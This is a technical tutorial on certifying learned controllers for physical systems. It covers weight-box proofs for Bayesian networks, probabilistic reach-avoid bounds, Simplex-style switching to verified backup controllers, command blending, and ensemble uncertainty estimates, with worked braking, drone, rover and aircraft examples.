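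Without retraining on counterexamples, five of the six searches failed. A failure means only that the search found no proof, so the box may still be safe. All the proofs assume that the engineer knows the plant's response f exactly and that the plant has no noise.

These networks are very small, and some larger ones pose a harder kind of problem. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies networks that use the same uncertain weight in more than one place, as convolutional networks for camera images do. A solver can't give each use its own independent range, because all the uses must have the same value. The constraints therefore contain products of unknowns, and Wurm proves that checking them is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for very small boxes and for networks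 that compute only linear functions of their inputs, which are easy to verify when the weights are known. Wurm leaves open the case where each weight appears only once. For fully connected ReLU networks, Lechner and colleagues' exact encoding seems to settle that case, since it leaves only linear constraints and the on-off choices that ordinary verifiers already handle.

### What the box costs

A draw falls inside the box only if every weight does, which becomes less likely as the number of weights grows. A normal weight lies within two standard deviations of its mean 95.45% of the time, but the chance that 100 independent weights all do is 0.9545^100, or 0.95%. The all-layer controller for the linear system has 65 random parameters, counting biases, and its box extends only half a standard deviation from each mean, so fewer than one draw in 10²⁷ would fall inside it.

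Rejecting whole draws is therefore impractical. If the weights are independent, the controller can get the same distribution by drawing each weight separately from a normal distribution truncated at the sides of the box. This takes almost no computation, but truncation reduces each weight's standard deviation to 0.88 of the original if the box extends two standard deviations on each side of the mean, 0.74 if it extends 1.5 and 0.28 if it extends 0.5.

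When only the output layer is random, the command is linear in the random weights, so truncating the weights to a box shrinks the command's variance by the same proportion as the weights' variance. The command keeps 77% of its variance with the widest box and would keep only 8% with a box of half a standard deviation. Regret bounds that rely on exact posterior draws also no longer apply, because the truncated distribution is not the posterior.

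### The proof covers the mean as well

Lechner and colleagues prove that, for every weight vector in the box and every state in the invariant set, the next state is also in the set. The mean weights are in the box, so a controller that always uses them is safe by the same proof. So is a controller whose weights an adversary picks from the box at every step. The proof doesn't use the probabilities of the draws, so sampling the weights at random adds nothing to the certificate.

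The same is true of worst-case guarantees that allow some probability of failure. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) bounds the chance that a software agent reaches an unsafe state, whichever controller is running. Let V_k(s) be the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state from state s within k steps. Then

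V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′),

where P gives the probabilities of the next state s′. A controller that chooses at random gets a weighted average of the sums for the individual actions. An average can't exceed the largest of them, so the bound depends only on the list of permitted actions. Nor can an average be lower than the smallest, so some fixed action is always at least as safe as the random mixture.

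In the braking example, where the posterior has a mean of 6 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², randomness even makes the car slower. A proof for every true a of at least 3 requires that v² never exceed 300. Driving at the speed that a full draw allows can break this limit, because any box around the mean contains the mean, and a draw there gives v² = 600.

Suppose the car instead uses a fraction k of each draw and rejects draws more than two standard deviations from the mean. The largest remaining draw is 8, so k can be at most 3/8. An average draw then gives a speed of 15 m/s, and only the largest gives 17.3 m/s. But the same proof would allow a car to drive at 17.3 m/s all the time. If the car rejects draws more than half a standard deviation from the mean, k can rise to 3/6.5, and an average draw gives 16.6 m/s. The sampling car therefore approaches the fixed controller's speed only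 as the range of accepted draws shrinks toward zero.

Anisimov and colleagues also use a box of weights, but without sampling. They want to retrain an agent for a new task while keeping it safe on the old one. They compute a large box around the trained weights within which the agent's top-rated action is safe in every critical state, and they clip the weights back to the box after each training step. In a small grid world where the agent crosses a frozen lake with holes, all the methods they compared learned the new layout. On the old layout, an average of 10% of runs were safe after ordinary retraining, 60% with a method that penalises large changes to important weights, and 100% with the box. Computing the box requires a finite list of states and an engineer who can label the unsafe moves.

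The certificate holds only if the agent always takes its most probable action. Certifying a state with M safe actions requires the network to give those actions more than M/(1 + M) of the total probability, so no unsafe action can be the most probable. If three of four actions are safe, those three need more than 75%. An agent that samples its actions could still take the unsafe one almost a quarter of the time.

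### Exploration and unpredictability

Randomness could still be worth having for reasons other than the certificate, such as exploration. Lechner and colleagues sketch a training scheme in which the controller collects data using weights sampled from the box, improves the mean weights and moves any that have left the box back to its edge. The new means are safe because they lie in the old box. But a new box around them can extend beyond the old one, so each round needs a new proof. At 877 seconds per proof, the time for the pendulum with all layers random, a hundred rounds would take about a day. Lechner and colleagues tested only the certification, not how well the scheme learns.

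Sampling also has limited value as exploration. The proof requires a known f, so the engineer can't learn anything about the plant from the draws that the proof doesn't already assume, though they might reveal something outside the proof, such as which driving style passengers prefer. If f is unknown, the proof has to cover every plausible f, as the braking proof covers every a of at least 3. Exploration can then be valuable, but it doesn't have to be random. A controller can apply planned test commands, such as a full-force stop on an empty road, and the same worst-case proof covers them if they are on the permitted list.

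Unpredictability is a better reason to sample, but only when there is an opponent. Suppose a vehicle must pass a pursuer on the left or the right, and both must choose a side at the same moment. If the pursuer knows the vehicle's fixed rule, it blocks the vehicle every time, whereas a coin toss lets the vehicle through half the time. Randomness therefore raises the guaranteed chance of passing from 0% to 50%, but it cannot guarantee success on every run. The pursuer also must not learn the result of the toss in advance, and a controller that holds one draw for many steps gives an observer time to work it out. None of Lechner and colleagues' tests includes such an opponent. In the collision task, the intruder flies straight ahead whatever the agent does.

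### Doubt about the plant, with a fixed controller

A Bayesian neural network can contribute more to a proof when it models the plant. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) train one to predict the plant's next state from its current state and the command. They use a deterministic controller, and note that a randomized one could not do better than the best deterministic one at their task, which is to reach a goal within N steps without entering an unsafe state.

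The probability of success is calculated backwards from the deadline. At step N, a state has value 1 if it is in the goal and 0 otherwise. At each earlier step, the value of a safe state outside the goal is the average value of the next state, taken over the noise and the posterior for the weights. Goal states keep the value 1 and unsafe states the value 0. After N steps back, the value of each state is its probability of success.

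For a neural network, this average has no exact formula, so Wicker and colleagues compute a lower bound. They divide the state space into cells and do the following for each cell at each time step:

1. Draw weights from the posterior and expand each draw into a small box.
2. Bound where the model can send any state in the cell, for any weights in the box and any noise up to a cut-off.
3. Keep the box if every cell it can lead to has a value of at least v, a chosen threshold.
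4. Multiply v by the posterior probability of the kept boxes and by the probability that the noise stays below the cut-off.

Ignoring noise, if weights with 95% of the posterior probability take a cell to the goal, its value is 0.95. If weights with 90% of the probability take an earlier cell to cells with that value, the earlier cell gets 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The noise cut-off lowers the bound further. Wicker and colleagues set it to cover 99% of the noise in each state variable, so with four variables each step multiplies the bound by at most 0.96, and a ten-step path can't be certified above 67%, however good the model is.

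Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point mass that had to steer around obstacles in three layouts. Controllers trained in the usual way reached the goal safely in about 80% of simulated runs, but their average certified probability was only about 20%. The researchers then chose, in each cell, whichever of 100 possible commands gave the highest bound. The average certified probability rose to between 60% and 79%, and the success rate in simulation rose to between 94% and 100%. Epistemic uncertainty affects the choice of command because greater uncertainty about a command's outcome tends to reduce its bound.

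The number of cells limits the method to small plants. With 50 divisions per state variable, four variables give 6 million cells and six give 16 billion. Certifying the point mass over 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores. Deeper models also make the bounds looser. The average bound fell from 0.81 with one hidden layer to 0.62 with three, although drawing more weights raised the three-layer figure to 0.87 and increased the run time by half. An earlier version of the work, *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), includes a simulated car with 25 state variables, but checks it for only one step.

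The certificate applies to the learned model, and an overconfident model can get a better certificate. Wicker and colleagues compared two ways of approximating the posterior. Variational inference is faster, but it gave epistemic uncertainty five to ten times lower than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which makes fewer assumptions about the posterior's shape. For controllers trained in the usual way, the average certified probability was 40% with variational inference and 21% with Monte Carlo. Success rates in simulation were 83% and 79%, so most of the difference in certified probability comes from how certain the model is.

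The calculation also redraws the model's weights at every step, although a real plant has one fixed set of properties. Its lower bound therefore may not hold for the real plant, and can be far too optimistic. Suppose a car's steering pulls it sideways by an unknown distance per step, with mean zero and standard deviation 1 cm, and the controller does not correct for it. If the pull is fixed, the car's offset after 100 steps has a standard deviation of 100 cm, and the chance that it exceeds 50 cm is 62%. If the pull is redrawn at every step, the errors mostly cancel, so the standard deviation is only 10 cm and the chance that the offset ever exceeds 50 cm is about one in a million.

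### Certificates since 2025

Recent work mostly replaces the grid of cells with a single function that covers all states. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which such a function never exceeds the true probability of success, for limited or unlimited time. According to *VeRecycle* (2025), the state of the art is to train a neural network as the function, using counterexamples, much as Lechner and colleagues found their invariant sets. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark that tests verification software on checking learned invariant sets.

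*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains the certificate and the controller together. The certificate is a function V that resembles a Lyapunov function but only has to fall on average. If V starts at no more than 1 and is at least β at every unsafe state, the plant reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β, which is 99% for a β of 100. This bound covers the whole run, so it does not get worse with every step as the one-in-a-million risk did.

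In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, Shen and Chou (2026) find that existing tools are often too conservative or too slow for planning during operation when the plant and controller are both neural networks. They therefore train both networks so that their outputs are easy to bound.

These methods certify a particular controller. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a certificate as a lower bound on the probability of success under a fixed policy. If training changes the policy, the old bound may no longer hold. A large network that is still learning therefore has to be certified repeatedly, while a simple backup controller that never changes has to be certified only once.

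## Choose a backup controller and write the switch

The Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is the usual way to make sure that a backup controller takes over in time. The backup's recoverable set is the set of states from which it is proved to keep the plant safe. A decision module sits between the two controllers and the plant. It checks each command the main controller proposes, then either passes it to the plant or runs the backup instead. The engineer has to verify both the decision module and the backup.

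### Why the switch is safe

Write f(x, u, w) for the next state when the plant is in state x, receives command u and meets disturbance w. Let β(x) be the backup's command in state x, and R the recoverable set. R must contain no unsafe state, and the backup must never leave it: if x is in R, then f(x, β(x), w) is in R for every allowed w. The decision module accepts a command u only if f(x, u, w) is in R for every allowed w. Otherwise it applies β(x). The safety proof takes three steps:

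1. The plant starts in R.
2. Suppose it is in R now. If the module accepts u, the next state is in R, because the module has just checked that. If the module rejects u, the backup acts, and the next state is in R because the backup never leaves R.
3. The plant is therefore in R at every step, and R contains no unsafe state.

The proof holds for any u and doesn't use an uncertainty score. A network with random weights is therefore as safe behind this switch as a well-trained one, though with random weights the backup will be in control most of the time. The proof does require a correct measurement of the state, a model whose allowed disturbances cover those of the real plant, and a decision module that responds in time.

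In the braking example, suppose the car can now see the stopped obstacle, d metres ahead. The backup brakes as hard as it can, decelerating at 3 m/s² or more. A state with speed v (in m/s) is recoverable if the car can stop within d metres at 3 m/s², which means v² ≤ 6d. While the backup brakes, v² falls by at least 6 for every metre travelled and 6d falls by exactly 6, so the car stays in the set of recoverable states.

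The module checks ten times a second, and the main controller commands a steady 15 m/s. The car may need up to 37.5 m to stop from that speed. When the obstacle is 40 m away, the module accepts the command because the car will still be 38.5 m away after the next step. At 38.5 m, the module rejects it because one more step would bring the car to 37 m. The backup controller then brakes, and the car stops at least 1 m short of the obstacle.

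### Two reasons to hand over

SAFE-CHEM and similar systems instead hand over control when an uncertainty score is high. That score can be low when the car is about to leave R, or high when the car is in no danger.

Suppose the main controller is an ensemble that drives by camera, and the obstacle is a pale trailer that every member mistakes for open sky. The members agree, so the score stays low. At 15 m they start to disagree, the score crosses its threshold and the backup brakes. At 15 m/s, a car with average brakes (6 m/s²) needs 18.75 m to stop, so it hits the trailer at 6.7 m/s. No controller that works through the brakes could have prevented this from that distance. If the score had crossed the threshold at 30 m, a car with average brakes would have stopped in time, but one with the weakest brakes the proof allows would still have hit the trailer at 6.7 m/s. The backup's proof is correct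 in both cases, but it doesn't cover a car doing 15 m/s at those distances.

An uncertainty trigger can also fail to fire just before a crash. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, tested one in simulated drone flights through forests. The drone's network compresses each camera image into a short code, and five predictors forecast the next code. When the predictors disagree strongly, the drone brakes and hovers. Lee traced 36 flights, 27 of which ended in a crash, and this fallback was not active in the last second before any of the crashes. This is partly because Lee had set the threshold to allow only about one false alarm in 20 minutes of flight. Another possible reason is that all five predictors receive the same code, so they will agree about an unfamiliar scene if the network gives it a familiar code.

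A decision module that measured d by radar would have braked for the trailer at 38.5 m. One that relied on the same camera would have missed it too, and a score can help in that case. The proof of Simplex allows the backup to take over in any state in R, for any reason. An engineer can therefore add the second trigger to the first, so that the main controller runs only if the next state is in R and the score is low. The certificate depends only on the first condition, so a low score must never overrule it. The second condition may help when the certificate's assumptions fail, for example if wet leaves reduce the deceleration below 3 m/s², but there is no proof that it will.

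The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which has a trigger of the first kind, has flown on F-16 fighters since the autumn of 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot in May 2016. The pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Around the time the instructor, flying nearby, made a third radio call for the student to recover, the system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller here was the pilot, and the system acted on where the aircraft was heading, so it didn't need to detect whether the pilot was conscious.

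### Where the recoverable set comes from

The main controller can use only states from which the backup can recover, so a good backup has a large recoverable set. If the car's backup braked at only 2 m/s², for comfort, the recoverable set would shrink to v² ≤ 4d, and a car that must always be able to stop within 50 m would be limited to 14.1 m/s instead of 17.3 m/s. The backup manoeuvre also has to end somewhere safe. A delivery robot can stop and stay there, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and an aeroplane can't stop in flight.

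R is a one-line formula for the car, but it takes more work for most plants. Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches. The first computes R in advance, often from a Lyapunov function. Their example is a mass on a damped spring, whose position p and velocity q must both stay between −1 and 1. The function V = 1.2p² + 0.2pq + 1.1q² decreases over time under the backup, so a mass that starts in the region V ≤ 1 stays there. This region is an ellipse that covers 69% of the permitted square. Some states outside the ellipse are also recoverable, and a decision module that uses the ellipse would hand over there unnecessarily. For plants with many state variables, the computed set may be far smaller than the true one, or it may be impossible to compute.

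The second approach tests single states while the plant is running. The decision module simulates the backup for a fixed time, starting from the state that a proposed command would lead to. It accepts the command if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a small set of states that the engineer has already proved safe. These could be states in which a car is parked, an aeroplane is circling in clear air, or a spacecraft is on an orbit that never meets its neighbour's. A small safe set is much easier to find than a large one, and a path that reaches it without breaking a limit stays safe for all later time. If the surroundings change, the module only has to update its simulation. But the simulation gets less reliable as the recovery gets longer, and if it only checks separate moments, it can miss a brief violation between them.

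You can also run the simulations in advance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, did this for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path on a pavement 2 m wide. Their backup controller steers towards a point on the path 1 m ahead and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s. They simulated it from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, about 1.2 million runs, and chose R to be a region from which the robot always settled back on the path. The robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path in those runs. They then subtracted 0.05 m, the distance the robot can cover between two checks, so that the module could test the current state and skip the prediction.

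On a test track with right-angled corners, the robot using this switch strayed up to 0.936 m, farther than on any of the random paths. It stayed within the 1 m limit, but with a margin of 6 cm instead of the expected 32 cm. A million simulations are good evidence about paths like the simulated ones, but they don't give the decision module a proved R.

Larger systems can have several main controllers, each with its own backup. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a rover with one controller that chooses destinations and another that steers. When the battery runs low, the first controller's backup sends the rover back to the last charging station. It times the return on the assumption that the trip back will take no more energy than the trip out. Only the steering controller's backup guarantees this, so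 when one controller hands over to its backup, the other must too. A single decision module could coordinate the switches, but with n pairs of controllers it would have to consider 2ⁿ combinations. The paper therefore states what each component assumes and guarantees, and uses these statements to derive the safety of the whole rover.

### A stored plan in place of a verified backup

Verifying a backup in advance can be the hardest part of the job, especially if the best available backup is itself a neural network or an optimiser. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. Their decision module always holds a complete plan that it has already checked. At every step:

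1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The backup proposes a plan that starts with that command and ends in a state where the plant can stay safely for good.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe for all time, it replaces the stored one. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the stored plan remains.
4. The plant carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module deletes that command from it.

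In the braking example, a typical plan is to hold the car's speed for a tenth of a second, then brake to a stop and stay there. If the car is too close for that plan to pass the check, it follows the rest of the last plan that passed, which is to brake.

The proof resembles the one for Simplex. The first stored plan is safe for all time. After the plant carries out a command, the rest of the plan is still safe, and the module replaces a plan only with another safe one. So the plant always has a safe plan to follow, even if both controllers are wrong or the computer that runs them crashes. The engineer still has to trust the model and the checking program.

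Such a system could be safe by rejecting every proposal, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove when the main controller keeps control. It does so at every step if three conditions hold: each of its commands leads to a state with a safe plan, the backup finds a safe plan that starts with the proposed command whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

They tested the design in two simulations. In the first, robots start on a circle of radius 10 and cross to the opposite side, and no two may come within 1.7 units of each other. Both controllers are optimisers, which the researchers made unreliable by stopping them early. A plan counts as safe for all time if it keeps the robots apart and finishes with them moving in straight lines that never cross. With seven robots, the backup proposed a plan in which two paths crossed. The module rejected it, and the robots moved safely apart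 by following the previous plan. With twelve robots, the module rejected ten proposals. All twelve reached their targets, and no pair came closer than 1.724 units.

In the second simulation, F-16s start at points around a circle and fly towards each other. The main controller steers each aircraft straight across. The backup consists of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had mostly analysed it for two aircraft at a time, and nobody had proved the networks safe. The decision module required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet (457 m) apart.

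| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with checked plans |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were also safe, but they sent the aircraft on wide detours. With checked plans, the aircraft flew almost straight and came closer together, because the module intervened only as much as the limit required. With fifteen, the aircraft formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

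A margin of half a foot is possible only if the simulation predicts the flight exactly. In a real flight, the limit itself would have to provide the buffer, since it is three times the 500 feet that define a near mid-air collision. When the model includes disturbances, the module has to check every path they could cause. The stored plan is a fixed list of commands that doesn't correct for them, so the range of possible positions widens with every step. A backup that reacts to the measured state can keep that range narrower.

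Computing time is also a limit. For the seven robots, a check that allowed for such disturbances took about 2 milliseconds. The F-16 simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. With fifteen aircraft and a decision every two seconds, a single processor could simulate only about 7 seconds ahead, while the aircraft need almost two minutes to cross the circle. A check that runs out of time doesn't make the aircraft unsafe, but they keep flying the old plan.

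### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the backup controller kept control after a handover until a person re-enabled the main controller. That makes sense after a software fault, but a learned controller may make one bad proposal in an hour of good ones. A rover that stops permanently after the first bad proposal will not finish its mission.

The simplest alternative is to hand control back as soon as the main controller's command passes the check. Suppose the car's brakes actually deliver 6 m/s². The backup takes over at 38.5 m, and a tenth of a second later the car is doing 14.4 m/s at 37.0 m. Holding that speed for one more step would keep the car in R, so the main controller gets control back. At the next step its command fails the check and the backup brakes again. For the next second, control switches between the two controllers every tenth of a second. The proof still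 holds because every state is in R, but the passengers would feel each switch.

A stricter condition for returning control, known as hysteresis, prevents this. If control returns only when v² ≤ 4d, the backup brakes for 0.7 seconds and the main controller then keeps control for 0.9 seconds. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) use hysteresis in *Neural Simplex Architecture* for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At full speed, the backup takes over when the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m, and control returns only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. For other systems, they simulate the main controller for several steps and return control if it would not trigger another handover. Neither rule affects safety, because the decision module still checks every command after the return.

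A controller may repeat its mistake when it regains control, so Phan and colleagues retrain it while the backup is running. At each step the network still proposes a command, but the real plant never executes it. Instead, a simulator predicts the state the command would have led to. The network receives a large penalty if that state is outside R, and the normal task reward otherwise.

The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs, which gave about 71,000 retraining steps. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its backup from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it reached a state that required a handover in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, those numbers were 8 and 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because most of them covered situations the network already handled. The obstacles stayed in the same places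 throughout, so the result shows improvement only on this course.

The second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which measures blood glucose and delivers insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes dangerously low glucose. The backup can't remove insulin already delivered, so it can only switch off the pump. A state is recoverable only if glucose would then stay above 4 mmol/L, so the handover must come well before glucose reaches that level. Phan and colleagues began with a deliberately undertrained network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The guarantee covers only low glucose, because switching off the pump can't correct high glucose.

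How a network is trained on rejected commands strongly affects whether it learns to avoid them. In a pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues first trained networks on the backup's command wherever it had replaced their own. These networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Networks trained on their own rejected commands, together with the penalty, did so in none. The first group's training data had never included the consequences of a bad command. A controller trained behind a switch could therefore be unsafe if an engineer later removes the switch.

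These networks were tiny by today's standards (the rover's had two layers of 64 neurons each), but later designs also need a rule for when to return control. The delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues uses a minimum dwell time, which serves the same purpose as the holding times for sampled controllers. After a handover, the backup keeps control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest it took to settle on the path in the simulations. The delay applies only to returning control, because the proof requires every handover to the backup to be immediate.

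Jäger and colleagues ran each controller 30 times on the track with right-angled corners. They trained one network fully and stopped training another early to make it unsafe.

| Controller | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Backup alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Trained network alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Trained network with switch | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Undertrained network alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
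| Undertrained network with switch | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |

The switch kept both networks within the 1 m limit, but the robot was hardly faster than with the backup alone, so a main controller that hands over often may not be worth using. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers 6.2 m during the dwell time, most of the 7.5 or 10 m to the next corner, where the network is likely to trigger another handover. On a gently curved track, the trained network rarely needed the backup, if at all, and the robot averaged 0.543 m/s, compared with the backup's 0.498 m/s.

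### Blending the two commands

Another way to avoid abrupt changes is to mix the commands. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, argue that hard switching makes a robot jittery. Their method, Bayesian Controller Fusion, treats each controller's command as a normal distribution. For the learned controller, an ensemble supplies the mean m₁ and the variance s₁². For a classical controller, the mean m₂ and the variance s₂² come from adding sensor noise to its inputs. The blended distribution has the mean

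(m₁s₂² + m₂s₁²)/(s₁² + s₂²),

so the controller with the smaller variance gets more weight. As the ensemble's members disagree more, the blend moves smoothly towards the classical controller.

Rana and colleagues trained the networks in simulation and tested them on real robots. On two routes through a cluttered office, the learned controller collided both times when it drove alone. The classical controller finished both routes but oscillated between obstacles and took 274 and 277 seconds. The blend finished in 135 and 117 seconds. A robot arm reached its goals 98.2% of the time with either the blend or the classical controller, and 78.6% of the time with the network alone. With the blend, it also held postures from which it could move more freely. Two routes are a small test, and learned navigation has improved since 2021, but with these networks the blend clearly worked better than either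 controller alone.

However, it has no safety proof, and the formula can turn two safe commands into an unsafe one. Suppose a car must pass an obstacle with its centre at least 2 m to either side of the obstacle's centre. The main controller plans to pass 2.5 m to the left and the backup 2.5 m to the right. If the backup gets weight k, the blend passes 2.5(1 − 2k) m to the left. With equal weights the car drives straight at the obstacle, and it hits it for any k between 0.1 and 0.9. Under the formula above, this happens unless one controller's standard deviation is at least three times the other's.

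Better uncertainty estimates don't remove the problem. If the ensemble's uncertainty grows gradually, k rises gradually too, and the blended command shifts from left to right, passing through commands that steer into the obstacle. Rana and colleagues also draw the final command at random from the blended normal distribution, which, like the Bayesian networks in the previous section, gives some probability to every command. A hard switch can also fail if the car is already swerving left when the backup steers right. Simplex rules this out because a state is in R only if the backup's manoeuvre succeeds from that state.

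Blending is harmless if every mixture of two safe commands is also safe. This is true of the car's speed on a straight road, because if 10 m/s and 17 m/s are both within the limit, so is every speed between them. In other cases, an engineer can send the blend through the decision module as the main controller's proposal. The module passes the blend if the next state is in R and otherwise runs the backup alone, so the proof holds and most changes are still smooth.

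The drone in Lee's simulations blends only by slowing down. As its predictors disagree more, it multiplies its velocity by a factor that falls from 1 to 0.5. The direction stays the same, so the left-or-right problem doesn't arise. But the drone still crashed in most of its missions with this rule. Adding a separate shield that doesn't use the disagreement score helped. The shield stores the obstacles that the depth camera has seen in the last 15 seconds, removes any part of the commanded velocity that would bring the drone too close to them, and backs the drone away if it gets too close anyway. Over 180 missions, the shield raised the success rate from 21.1% to 52.2% and cut crashes from 72.2% to 22.2%, but timeouts rose from 2.8% to 23.3%.

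The first version of the shield also limited the drone to 1 m/s whenever the score was raised. This limit was active for 18 seconds per mission and caused flights to time out, so Lee disabled it. The shield's own flying was a more serious weakness. In a trial of 36 missions, the shield was steering the drone during ten of the first version's eleven crashes and seven of the second version's nine. Lee proves that the shield's velocity rule keeps the drone clear of a single stationary obstacle if the drone follows every command exactly. But the simulated drone takes 0.24 seconds to start responding and about another half second to approach the commanded velocity, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Nobody had verified the controller that the shield took over from, or proved from which states the shield itself could recover.

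## Measure the uncertainty and check that it follows the error

An uncertainty score can measure doubt about the command, the plant model, the current state estimate or the predicted risk. Each kind of doubt rises in different situations, so an engineer has to choose which to measure. The table shows roughly what would happen in the braking example.

| Situation | Command | Plant model | State estimate | Predicted risk |
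|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle with equal room on both sides | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Unfamiliar road surface, no obstacle nearby | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Unfamiliar road surface, obstacle 50 m ahead | Low | High | Low | High |
| Fog, obstacle somewhere between 30 and 70 m ahead | Low | Low | High | High |

In the first row, some networks in an ensemble steer left and others steer right. Both manoeuvres are safe, but the commands differ widely. Suppose one plant model predicts a deceleration of 5 m/s² on the unfamiliar surface and another predicts 7 m/s². At 24.5 m/s, they predict stopping distances of 60 m and 43 m. If the obstacle is 50 m away, only the first model predicts a crash. If it is 200 m away, neither does, although their predicted decelerations differ by the same amount.

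In SAFE-CHEM, Jones and colleagues measure uncertainty in the command by the variance among their networks. This variance peaks during grasping in the lifting and pick-and-place tasks. Because grasping is uncertain even when nothing is wrong, their system hands over control only when more than two of the command's seven components show sustained high variance. Uncertainty in the command also mixes doubt about safety with doubt about the controller's other goals, such as arriving quickly. For that reason, Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) measured uncertainty in the predicted probability of a collision instead, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*.

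### Formulas and costs

Suppose M networks predict the values μ₁ to μ_M, with average μ̄. Their disagreement is the variance

D = Σ(μ_m − μ̄)² / (M − 1).

If each member also predicts a noise variance σ_m², as in the ensemble of Frauenknecht and colleagues, the total variance is approximately the average σ_m² (the aleatoric part) plus D (the epistemic part). For example, if five networks predict decelerations of 5.8, 6.1, 5.9, 6.2 and 6.0 m/s², each with a noise variance of 0.09, then D is 0.025 and the total is 0.115. A trigger that used the total would respond mostly to noise that more data can't remove.

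For a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether the car will crash, entropy replaces variance. The entropy of a probability p is H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) splits the entropy of the average prediction into the members' average entropy plus a remainder that comes from their disagreement. If two networks both predict a 50% chance of a crash, the total entropy is 0.69 and the disagreement is zero. If one predicts 1% and the other 99%, the total is still 0.69, but disagreement accounts for 0.64 of it.

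The same formulas work for a Bayesian neural network if you draw several sets of weights from the posterior and treat each as an ensemble member. Dropout approximates this with less computation. It switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. At run time, you leave this random switching on, pass the same input through the network T times and measure the spread of the outputs. The Laplace approximation needs no samples. It fits a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ to the weights around their trained values and estimates the output's variance as gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights.

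| Method | Training | Storage | Each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | M networks | M networks | M passes |
| Dropout | One network | One network | T passes |
| Bayesian network with independent normal weights | One network, with extra parameters | A mean and a variance for each weight | One pass per draw |
| Laplace approximation | One network, then the matrix Σ | One number for each pair of weights | One pass and the gradient g |

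Ataei and Dhiman (2024) measured the memory each method needs for a network with 361 weights in *DADEE*. Five such networks took 7 kilobytes, while the Laplace approximation took 523 kilobytes, nearly all of it for the matrix. At the same four bytes per number, the matrix for a network with a million weights would take 4 terabytes. Smaller approximations of the matrix exist, but Ataei and Dhiman note that they make the predictions less accurate.

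Computing time limits the number of samples. Lütjens and colleagues needed 32 milliseconds for a hundred passes on a small cloud server, about a third of the time available to a controller that decides ten times a second. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) used 50 networks in simulation but only 5 on the real robot, so that the robot could respond in time. Both figures come from small networks on old hardware, but computing time still grows in proportion to the number of passes.

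### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement can't measure an error that all the members make. Suppose the right answer is y and member m predicts y + b + e_m. Here b is the shared error, and the e_m are independent errors with mean zero and variance s². The average prediction is y + b + ē, where ē is the average of the e_m, so its expected squared error is

b² + s²/M.

But each member's distance from the average is (y + b + e_m) − (y + b + ē) = e_m − ē. The shared error b cancels, so the expected value of D is just s².

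The five networks above had a disagreement of 0.025 and an average prediction of 6 m/s². Suppose they were trained on stops on dry roads, where 6 is correct. Then b is zero and the expected squared error is 0.005, a typical error of 0.07 m/s². Now suppose the road is wet and the car can only brake at 4 m/s², but nothing in the networks' input reveals this. The predictions and D stay the same, while the expected squared error rises to 4.005. Using fifty networks would only lower it to 4.0005. The car drives at 24.5 m/s, the speed that suits a deceleration of 6, and hits the obstacle at 14 m/s.

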